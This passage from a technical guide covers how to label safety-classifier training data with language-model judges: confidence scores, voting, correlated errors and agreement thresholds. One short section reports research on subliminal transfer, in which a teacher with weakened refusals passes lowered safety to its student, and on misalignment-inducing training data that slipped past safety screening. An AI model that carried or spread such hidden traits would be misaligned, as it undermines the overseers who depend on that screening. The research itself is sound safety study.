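Repeated sampling may be unnecessary for a teacher that answers in one word, because it only estimates the probability that the model had already assigned to that word. The estimate is also coarse, since a verdict with a probability of 0.9 gets five identical votes 59% of the time (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵), and then looks the same as one with a probability of 0.999. If the program that runs the model exposes the raw scores for the two labels, the developer can compute the probability directly, using the earlier formula for soft labels with T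 = 1.

Hu tested this on six open models with about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets. For all six, the token probability was the best predictor of wrong verdicts, and agreement across five sampled answers was weaker. Qwen2.5-32B had an error rate of 13.6% on all items and 4.4% on the half it was most confident about. The error rate fell least for OLMo-2-7B, from 32% to 25%. That model missed more than half of the harmful items.

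The probabilities were far too high. Hu had to divide the differences between raw scores by 2.7 to 9.0 to make the probabilities match actual accuracy. This correction makes a large difference to a developer who keeps every example above 0.95, but none to one who keeps the most confident half, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

A developer can also ask the teacher to state its confidence as a number. In the same tests, ratings from 1 to 10 matched actual accuracy more closely than token probabilities did, but were worse at picking out errors. Stated numbers also cluster, which leaves few distinct thresholds to choose from. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which they mostly fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five.

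Token probabilities aren't always available or useful. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) notes that many commercial models don't provide them, and that they exceed 0.999 when the judge fills in a structured form. In three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities were higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. A likely reason is that when a judge reasons first, its reasoning determines the verdict, so the verdict's probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning is sound. Repeating the judgement helps here, because the reasoning can differ each time. Qi and colleagues instead computed a confidence score from the reasoning, using signs such as whether the judge's intermediate checks support its verdict.

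Guards that name the violated categories need one more step. Llama Guard writes "unsafe" followed by codes such as S1 and S3. Suppose it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6, then continues with S1 (0.7) or S3 (0.3), and adds S1 after S3 half the time. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, compare three ways to score S1:

- The conditional probability is that of S1 at the point where the model writes it, 0.7.
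- The joint probability includes the words before it: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- The marginal probability adds up all outputs that contain S1: 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.51.

The marginal probability worked best. For Llama Guard 3 on the BeaverTails dataset, it gave an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.640 for the other two. It takes more computation, because the program has to follow several possible outputs for each text.

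### Asking several models

A single model can be consistently and confidently wrong, but a panel of different models catches errors that only one of them makes. Qwen3Guard's panel consisted of several Qwen models, including one with 72 billion parameters and one with 235 billion. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes combining their votes, using a small human-labelled sample as a reference. This produced the F1 above 0.9 mentioned earlier. The most common answer determined the category of harm.

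The proportion of wrong labels at an F1 of 0.9 depends on how many of the texts are harmful. If precision and recall are both 0.9, 10% of the labels are wrong when half the texts are harmful, but only 4% when a fifth are. The Qwen team still found label noise in its data after the vote. It then split the data in two and used models trained on each half to correct the labels of the other.

A panel can also check the label an example was meant to have. Praharaj and Kasundra kept a synthetic example if at least two of three models matched its intended categories. At Apple, Ilin and colleagues had each model on a panel return a verdict, a confidence level and any categories of harm. Their filter dropped an example if the majority contradicted its label with confidence above a threshold. It also dropped an example labelled unsafe if the judges didn't find it unsafe, whatever their confidence.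 This stricter test for unsafe labels will tend to reduce the student's false alarms, but it will also discard some harmful examples that the judges fail to recognise.

A panel of models does not necessarily label more accurately than one stronger model. Xiang and colleagues compared the majority label of three open models from different developers with expert labels on 150 examples, leaving out three-way ties. The majority was right 95.3% of the time, and a single stronger model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, was right 96.0% of the time, a difference of one example. They also used the panel's votes to sort the training data by difficulty, which a single label from the stronger model would not have allowed. After filtering and balancing, the set had 4,625 unanimous examples, 4,950 with a two-to-one vote and 287 on which all three models chose different labels.

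### Weighting the votes

A plain vote treats all models alike, even if one is careful and another flags anything that mentions a weapon. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes and weights them accordingly. The method gives each judge a confusion matrix, which records how often the judge gives each verdict for each true class. Suppose half the examples are harmful and three judges have these rates:

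| Judge | Says "harmful" when the text is harmful | Says "harmful" when the text is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 40% |

A "harmful" vote from A multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The same vote from B or C multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, because B and C flag more harmless text than A does. A "harmless" vote from A divides the odds by 9, and a "harmless" vote from B or C divides them by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6.

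Now suppose A says "harmless" and the other two say "harmful". The odds start at 1, since half the examples are harmful, and become

1 × (1/9) × 2.25 × 2.25 = 0.56.

The probability of harm is 0.56 / 1.56 = 0.36. The example gets the label "harmless" with an agreement score of 0.64, although most of the votes were for "harmful".

Nobody knows the confusion matrices at the start, so the method alternates between estimating the judges and estimating the labels:

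1. Take each example's share of "harmful" votes as a first estimate of the probability that it is harmful.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each judge's confusion matrix and the overall share of harmful examples.
3. Recompute each example's probability with the odds calculation above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, each example counts as partly harmful and partly harmless. If four examples get three, two, one and no "harmful" votes out of three, their harmless parts are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which add up to 2. If judge B flagged the first three examples, the harmless parts of those three add up to 0 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, so the first estimate of B's false-positive rate is 1/2, or 50%.

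Dawid and Skene's method assumes that the judges err independently on examples of the same true class. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states this assumption when applying the method to language-model judges. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a newer weighting model, reports that weights learned from the judges alone inherit any bias that all the judges share. It also reports that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to become equally accurate. That matters less with 100,000 examples. A developer with a gold set can instead measure the confusion matrices directly. Weighting helps little with identical repeats by one teacher, because every repeat has the same error rates.

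### Five independent judgments

Suppose the teacher judges each example in the pool of 100,000 five times, and each judgment is right with probability 0.85. Suppose also that the judgments are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more likely. The probability that exactly r of the five are right is then

P(r) = C(5, r) × 0.85^r × 0.15^(5 − r),

where C(5, r) is the number of ways to choose which r judgments are right.

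| Right judgments | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85⁵ | 44.37% |
| 4 | 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 | 39.15% |
| 3 | 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² | 13.82% |
| 2 | 10 × 0.85² × 0.15³ | 2.44% |
| 1 | 5 × 0.85 × 0.15⁴ | 0.22% |
| 0 | 0.15⁵ | 0.01% |

The majority is right when at least three judgments are, which happens in 44.37 + 39.15 + 13.82 = 97.3% of cases. Voting therefore raises purity from 85% to 97.3% without discarding any examples.

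With a threshold of 4 out of 5, the filter keeps an example if at least four judgments are right or at least four are wrong. Coverage is 44.37 + 39.15 + 0.22 + 0.01 = 83.7% after rounding, and purity is 83.52 / 83.74 = 99.7%. All five judgments are right in 44.37% of cases and wrong in less than 0.01%, so requiring a unanimous vote gives 44.4% coverage and 99.98% purity.

| Rule | Examples kept | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Purity |
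|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, keep everything | 100,000 | 97,339 | 2,661 | 97.3% |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 83,744 | 83,521 | 223 | 99.7% |
| All 5 agree | 44,378 | 44,370 | 8 | 99.98% |

Most of the remaining errors under majority voting come from 3–2 votes. The two minority votes cancel two of the majority votes, so a 3–2 result is exactly as reliable as a single judgment, at 13.82 / (13.82 + 2.44) = 85%. A 4–1 result is right 99.5% of the time. Dropping the 3–2 votes removes 2,438 wrong labels and 13,818 correct ones. Whether that helps depends on how the student responds to noise and to having less data.

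These figures hold only if every example is equally difficult and every judgment is independent. Five judgments by the same teacher are unlikely to meet either condition, so purity at the same threshold will probably be lower. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-32B had a similar starting accuracy of 86.4%. When confidence was measured by token probabilities instead of votes, the most confident half of its labels were 95.6% correct, well below the 99.98% calculated here for the 44% of examples with unanimous votes.

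## Mistakes that agreement does not reveal

Five judgments by one teacher aren't independent if the teacher misreads a rule. If it treats the words "break into" as a sign of harm, it will label the question about protecting an email account harmful all five times, and the wrong label will have an agreement score of 1. This is a shared error, a mistake that appears in every judgment of an example.

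### Five votes with shared errors

Take the same pool of 100,000 prompts and a teacher that is again right 85% of the time on average. This time, all five judgments are wrong together on 10% of the prompts. On the other 90% the judgments are independent, and each is right with probability 0.944, since 0.9 × 0.944 = 0.85. The binomial formula from the last section, applied to those 90,000 prompts, gives these results:

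| Rule | Examples kept | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Purity | Purity if all judgments were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, keep everything | 100,000 | 89,858 | 10,142 | 89.9% | 97.3% |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 97,522 | 87,518 | 10,004 | 89.7% | 99.7% |
| All 5 agree | 77,628 | 67,628 | 10,000 | 87.1% | 99.98% |

A stricter threshold now makes the labels worse. Raising the threshold improves purity only if the examples it removes are wrong more often than the ones it keeps. The 3–2 votes are 94.4% correct and the 4–1 votes are 99.98% correct, both better than the pool as a whole. The 10,000 shared errors all have unanimous votes, so no threshold can remove them. Raising the threshold from four votes to five discards 19,890 correct labels and 4 wrong ones.

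Shared errors lower purity even when they are rarer. If all five judgments are wrong together on only 2% of prompts, with the same average accuracy, raising the threshold from a majority to four of five increases purity from 96.1% to 97.5%, but requiring all five to agree reduces it to 96.0%.

The developer can't see any of this in the votes. In the example with 10% shared errors, 77.6% of prompts get a 5–0 vote, 19.9% a 4–1 vote and 2.5% a 3–2 vote. A better teacher that has no shared errors and is right 94.4% of the time on every prompt would produce 75.1%, 22.1% and 2.8%. The two sets of votes look nearly the same, but about one in eight of the first teacher's unanimous labels is wrong, compared with almost none of the second's.

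### How often models are wrong together

A model can often give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers that 53 people in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI models, 50 per question. On a set of very hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its error rate over all cases was 52%, so a filter at 80% agreement would have discarded almost a quarter of the answers and lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tried them, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. Most safety examples are much easier than these questions, and the model dates from 2025, so a developer should expect an error rate far below 48%.

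Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. If a safety label has only two classes, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same example.

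Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

For two judges that are each wrong 15% of the time, this is 0.0225 + 0.1275ρ. Suppose the developer keeps only the examples on which they agree:

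| Correlation of errors, ρ | Both wrong | Purity of the agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 97.0% |
| 0.4 | 7.4% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 85.0% |

The top row is the check of the intended label from the last section. At the bottom, the second judge adds nothing.

In the five-vote example with 10% shared errors, ρ is 0.63, which isn't an extreme assumption. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.60 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose between replies across 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Those models come from three different companies, so the errors in five judgments by one teacher would probably be at least as correlated. However, the judges matched the dataset's labels only 71% of the time. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the example right appears to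 make the same mistake, so wrong labels may account for part of the correlation.

Using a stronger teacher reduces the number of errors but may raise the share that other strong models also make. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much the mistakes of 130 models overlapped, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The overlap grew with capability, even between models from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern.

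### Where safety judges disagree

Agreement between safety judges depends heavily on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same replies and asked six yes-or-no questions about each. One group of 300 replies concerned advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and automated decisions, such as hiring, while another group of 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. The figures below show Krippendorff's alpha for the English replies, followed by the raw percentage of matching answers in brackets.

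| Question | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it a refusal? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The judges gave the same verdict on the safety of regulated advice 74% of the time, which is no better than chance because most verdicts were "safe". Two judges that independently answered "safe" at random 85% of the time would match on 74.5% of replies. An agreement score based on vote share will likewise be high in any category where the judges nearly always give one label, however well they assess the text.

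The researchers also translated the replies into five languages to test whether each judge's verdicts would stay the same. GPT-4o Mini gave the same safety verdict to every reply about regulated advice in all six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the English ones unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly labelled them safe. A filter that checked labels by repeating the judgment with GPT-4o Mini would have kept every reply in this category, and the labels would have reflected one answer to an unresolved question about the policy. The study has no reference labels, so it can't show which answer was right.

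Vishnubhotla and colleagues closely read one judge's verdicts in English and Hindi and found that the judge was better at detecting appropriate content than at detecting omissions. It labelled one English reply safe although the reply had no warning, then labelled the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking one. Shared errors are therefore likely on rules that require a reply to contain something, such as a disclaimer.

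Attacks also cause mistakes that agreement does not reveal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they did only slightly better than chance on adversarial material.

### When the wording of the policy decides the label

Five judgments that use the same policy text can also share an error caused by its wording. Zhang's experiment with 12 judge prompts found that wording had large effects, but the prompts may have differed slightly in meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had three people certify that each rewritten policy kept the same rules, exceptions and burden of proof. Judges then applied the original and rewritten policies to records of what AI agents had done. To separate the effect of wording from chance, the researchers also repeated the original prompt three times at temperature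 zero and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between these runs.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed on repeating the same prompt | Further changes after equivalent rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | none |

Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash look very reliable if a developer only repeats the prompt, but rewording the policy exposes several times as many unstable verdicts. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the rules to a section at the front disrupted Claude and DeepSeek the most, changing up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts came from equivalent rewordings of the policy on cases where the human labels were clear.

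In the same study, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. Judges should respond to the rules, but this means that a policy slightly stricter than the developer intended can lead them to label thousands of safe examples as unsafe, with high agreement.

*Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim, 2026) measured accuracy instead of stability, using 520 human-labelled exchanges about finance. Llama Guard 3 was right on 59.6% of them with one of three sets of instructions and 84.2% with another. For gpt-oss-20B, a larger model that reasons before answering, accuracy stayed between 91.0% and 92.3%. Some variation is legitimate because the instructions framed the question differently, with one set asking about harmful behaviour and another about breaches of a policy. But the human labels stayed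 the same whichever instructions were used, and a 25-point swing in accuracy is too large for a teacher.

### A teacher judging its own text

In label-first generation, the same model often writes an example and then checks it, so its errors in the two steps are unlikely to be independent. If the teacher misinterprets the policy as forbidding all questions about how break-ins work, it will write such a question when asked for a harmful prompt and later label it harmful. The intended and assigned labels match because both steps rest on the same misreading. At ρ = 0.4, the purity of the matched labels would be 91.3% instead of 97.0%.

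Judges may also be biased towards text that resembles their own. Goel and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models favour their own outputs, and found that this bias extends to other models that make similar mistakes. Nine judges marked free-text answers from a range of models as right or wrong without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after controlling for accuracy.

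These judges marked answers to factual and technical questions. Marking replies as harmful is a different task, and the bias could be weaker or take another form. The teacher might be too lenient towards replies in its own style. In the study above, GPT-4o Mini wrote the regulated advice and also gave the single verdict on all of it. Its leniency could equally come from how it interpreted "safe", since several other judges mostly agreed with it.

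A simple precaution is to have a model from another family do the labelling, as in HarmAug, and not to show it the intended label.

### Panels of different model families

Many errors caused by a policy's wording affect only one model, so a majority vote among several models can correct them. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases. For any two judges, both changed their verdicts in less than 20% of the cases where at least one did.

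A panel does much less about errors that the models have in common. One way to express the loss is the effective number of independent votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. With ρ = 0.391, the nine judges amounted to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

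All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous labels were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than others, since the majority label was right on 90.9% of these pairs and only 63.1% of the rest. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the labels counted as wrong are debatable.

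Choosing models from different developers may do little to reduce shared errors. The most closely correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models on factual claims and other true-or-false tasks, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. For one type of classifier, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The gain is small because, as the formula above shows, part of the overlap comes from the error rates themselves, and a less accurate second model can cancel the benefit of lower correlation.

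Even a different kind of judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper type of judge.

There is more support for mixing strong and weak models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six frontier models, the effective number of votes on the safety pairs rose from 2.0 to 3.1, and the majority's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. Part of that gain comes from how ties were scored, because they counted as errors and were possible with six judges but not with eleven. On a general benchmark, the three most accurate judges alone scored 93.3%, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

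In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, both models in a pair accepted between 0.5% and 29% of false claims, depending on the pair and the dataset. Rather than choosing judges by developer, it therefore makes more sense to test candidates on a few hundred human-labelled examples and choose those that are accurate and rarely wrong on the same examples.

### Hidden traits in generated data

Screening can also miss problems other than wrong labels. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that training data written to make a model misaligned had passed safety screening in tests. Researchers also study a related effect called subliminal learning, in which traits pass from teacher to student through data with no visible connection to those traits.

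In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Qwen and Llama, by altering their internal activations. These teachers then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and new copies of the original models, the students, were trained on the answers. With the strongest alteration, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of a set of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. The Qwen student picked up 61% of its teacher's loss of safety, and the Llama student 32%. When the alteration was mild, the Llama student picked up almost nothing.

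A student can pick up a teacher's traits more strongly when it trains on more of the teacher's data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a preference for one of 16 animals and had them write lists of numbers. The student's preference for the intended animal grew more than its preference for any alternative in 2 of the 16 cases after training on 1,000 examples, and in 14 after training on 40,000. A check on a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

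The students in these experiments were language models that write text, not safety classifiers. No one appears to have tested whether a student that only outputs labels can pick up such traits. König and colleagues note that earlier work found transfer may fail between different base architectures, so transfer would be less likely when a large chat model teaches a small encoder. A guard built on a small Qwen model and taught by a larger one is closer to the conditions of the experiments.

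### Checking unanimous labels by hand

Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. A developer can ask each judge whether a text breaks a rule and, separately, whether it complies with the rule. A judge that answers yes to both has made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues applied this test to pairs of opposite claims, and it exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, at least one model was consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts alone can't distinguish two models that are consistently wrong from two that are right.

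Someone therefore has to read a sample of the labels, including unanimous ones, because a filter based on agreement never removes those. In the five-vote example, 12.9% of the 77,628 unanimous labels are wrong. A random sample of 200 of them would contain about 26 wrong labels, and the estimated error rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the judgments were independent, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no wrong labels. Finding no errors in n labels means, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 labels. At the 8.3 cents per label Hakimi and colleagues paid, 200 labels would cost about $17, though labels in a specialist subject such as chemistry would cost far more.

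The sample should be drawn separately for each category of the policy and for each label. Suppose regulated advice makes up 5% of the unanimous labels and half of its labels are wrong. A general sample of 200 would include about 10 of these examples and 5 of the errors, which the developer could easily dismiss as a low overall error rate. A sample of 100 from that category would show about 50 errors. To get the purity of the whole set from such samples, the developer weights each category by its share of the kept examples:

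purity = Σ (share of category c × purity of category c).

If 5% of the labels are 50% pure and the other 95% are 99% pure, the overall purity is 0.025 + 0.9405, or about 96.6%. An unweighted average of the two rates would give 74.5%.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) had three models vote on whether replies were harmful, then compared the majority label with human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies in each language. Agreement averaged about 94%. The sample covered all majority labels, including those from split votes, so it doesn't show how many of the unanimous labels were wrong.

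The readers should work from the written policy without seeing the teacher's label, which could influence them. If they find many wrong labels in a category, the developer has to find the rule that the teacher misreads, clarify it or add examples to the labelling prompt, and relabel the whole category. Raising the threshold won't help. The next check needs a fresh random sample, because the prompt was corrected using the first sample and will do unusually well on it.

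## Choosing the agreement threshold

After clarifying the rules that the teacher misreads, a developer still has to decide how much agreement to require on everything else. The same threshold can produce different levels of purity, depending on whether the judgments share errors. In the two five-vote examples, requiring four votes gave 99.7% purity when the judgments were independent and 89.7% when a tenth of the prompts had shared errors. Published pipelines mostly rely on rules of thumb, although developers can measure a threshold's effect with only a few hundred human labels.

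### Rules of thumb

Unanimity is the strictest rule. It leaves almost no wrong labels if the judges err independently, but it can discard most of the data. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on restoring safety to fine-tuned models, three open models judged 275,966 outputs and all agreed on only 22.4%. One pair of these models agreed on only 36.2%. The researchers used the majority label instead.

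A simple majority discards no data when an odd number of judges choose between two classes, because one class always wins. *CHILLGuard* (2026) describes a training set for Chinese-language guards, labelled by a vote of several language models. The winning label matched the consensus of three trained annotators 86.4% of the time. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model on this set raised its F1 from 0.43 to 0.64 on one outside benchmark and from 0.47 to 0.70 on another. Labels of that quality can evidently improve a guard considerably, though the experiment doesn't show whether a stricter vote would have improved it more.

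A majority rule can remove examples if it requires the majority to match an intended label. Praharaj and Kasundra used a two-out-of-three rule of this kind to build a test set of about 2,300 examples. Two out of three is a lenient threshold for a test set, where a wrong label causes a classifier's correct answer to be counted as an error.

A round threshold such as 0.8 is easy to explain and sounds strict. In *Back-Training excels Self-Training at Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Question Generation*, Kulshreshtha, Belfer and colleagues (2021) collected 104,000 search questions. To select those about machine learning, they trained a classifier on 1,000 expert-labelled questions and kept the questions to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8. This left 46,000, and the classifier was right on 92 of the 100 questions they checked. The check supports the 0.8 cut-off, but they didn't report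 results for other cut-offs. A less round threshold isn't necessarily better justified. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) matched documents to instruction templates with a similarity threshold of 0.865, which they chose by hand.

When agreement is measured as a vote share, the effect of a 0.8 threshold depends on the number of votes. It requires four votes out of five or eight out of ten, but all three out of three, since two out of three is 0.67. With five votes and two classes, the majority share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 produce the same filter.

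When the judge gives a score instead of a class, the scoring instructions can supply a natural cut-off. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) used a model to grade the actions of a web-browsing agent from 0 to 10 and set the cut-off at 5, which the scoring instructions defined as partially correct. Patel and colleagues kept instruction-answer pairs that scored at least 4 out of 5.

Some developers keep only examples that get the top score. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, used this rule to clean two sets of test questions about technical manuals. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated each question-answer pair from 1 to 10, and they discarded every pair that scored below 10. The rule removed 26% of one set and 32% of the other. In a sample of 100 pairs, human annotators found 24 that were vague or incomplete, and the filter caught about 71% of those. The pairs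 it missed had all scored 10, so catching them would take a better judge or better instructions.

The last common rule is to keep a fixed share of the data. Kulshreshtha and colleagues did this at another stage of their project, setting thresholds that kept 75% of their synthetic pairs of questions and passages. The rule suits scores with no natural scale, such as the log-likelihoods they used, and it fixes the size of the training set in advance. Filtering changed their results very little. In their main method, a measure of overlap with human-written questions rose from 18.5 to 18.6 or 18.7, depending on the filter. Training was faster because it used a quarter less data.

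A fixed share removes a quarter of the examples whether 2% or 40% of the labels are wrong. It also fits vote shares badly because they allow only certain coverages, which are 44.4%, 83.7% and 100% in the pool of 100,000 with independent judgments. To keep exactly 75%, the developer would have to drop some of the examples with 4–1 votes at random, which wouldn't improve purity.

### What threshold sweeps have found

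A threshold sweep applies several thresholds to the same data and compares the results. The simplest kind measures only the labels. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) trained guards to give the same verdict on different wordings of a reply. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether each one kept the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested its judgments on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting pairs rated 4 or higher as equivalent.

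When the filter accepted every pair that the judge answered "yes" to, 64% of the accepted pairs were equivalent (precision), and the filter accepted 57% of all equivalent pairs (recall). Pinneri and Louizos then accepted a "yes" only if the judge gave it a high enough probability. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Lowest probability accepted | Pairs accepted | Of these, equivalent | Precision | Recall |
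|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 301 | 193 | 64.1% | 57.1% |
| 0.80 | 160 | 116 | 72.5% | 34.3% |
| 0.90 | 99 | 77 | 77.8% | 22.8% |
| 0.95 | 59 | 49 | 83.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.98 | 24 | 22 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 1.8% |

Each gain in purity means losing more correct pairs than the one before. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 removes 98 of the 108 wrong pairs but also 144 of the 193 correct ones. The figures at the bottom are based on very few pairs, so 22 correct out of 24 is compatible with a true precision from 74% to 98%.

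The definition of a correct label matters as much as the threshold. Counting pairs rated 3.5 or higher as equivalent raises the precision of the plain "yes" from 64% to 81% with no change to the filter. Purity would probably also be higher on real paraphrases, since sentences generated to preserve the original's meaning will match it more often than two benchmark sentences match each other. Pinneri and Louizos didn't train guards at different thresholds, so the sweep doesn't show which threshold would have produced the best guard.

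He et al. trained a student at each cut-off. Their teacher was an OpenAI agent that operates a web browser, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, graded each of its steps. Each version of the 7-billion-parameter student trained on 100,000 steps, so the comparison tests the quality of the steps rather than their number. The table shows how often each version completed web tasks on a single attempt, and how often it succeeded at least once in four attempts.

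| Cut-off | Success on one attempt | Success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 40.2% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 64.2% |
| 6 | 41.3% | 64.2% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 62.7% |

Raising the cut-off from 2 to 4 helped a great deal, and raising it further made little difference. The midpoint did best on one measure and a cut-off of 4 did best on the other. The gaps are too small to establish a best value, particularly since the grader's scores varied by 0.81 points on average when it graded the same step five times. The sweep supports removing clearly bad steps but gives no reason to keep only nearly perfect ones.

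Holding the amount of data constant also hides the main drawback of a strict cut-off, which is that the developer has to run the teacher for much longer to collect 100,000 high-scoring steps. With a fixed pool, a strict filter would instead leave fewer examples, and a comparison at constant size doesn't show whether a smaller, cleaner set trains a better student.

The labels in this experiment were noisy. He et al. graded 100 steps by hand and agreed with o4-mini on 73 of them. They accepted 36 (77%) of the 47 steps that o4-mini scored 5 or above, and would have kept 16 of the 53 it scored below 5.

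The best threshold can also vary between data sources. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 16 public datasets. The developers used a separate scoring model to filter four of the largest, and chose each dataset's threshold by training on that dataset alone. They compared filtered examples with an equal number of random ones (for instance, 20,000 of each). Filtering helped some datasets considerably and others much less. The best threshold might also differ between the categories of a safety policy, in which case a single threshold would suit some categories better than others.

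No published study appears to compare safety classifiers trained at several agreement thresholds, so the evidence on how the threshold affects student models comes from other tasks. The closest safety experiment, in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), tests only one rule. The paper describes a small guard that also marks which words make a prompt unsafe. In one version, the training labels marked a word as unsafe only if three open models all chose it. A guard trained on these labels was substantially worse at marking words than one trained on labels from the paper's own method. Requiring unanimity may have left too many unsafe words unmarked, but the two sets of labels also differed in other ways, so the strict vote may not be the cause.

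Web actions are also a poor proxy for safety labels. A mediocre action may still help complete a task, but a harmful prompt labelled "harmless" trains the classifier to contradict the policy. A safety classifier could therefore be more sensitive to the agreement threshold than the web agent was.

### Measuring purity and coverage

Since results from other projects transfer so poorly, a developer should measure thresholds on the actual pool:

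1. Draw a random sample of examples before filtering, and have people label them, again without seeing the teacher's labels.
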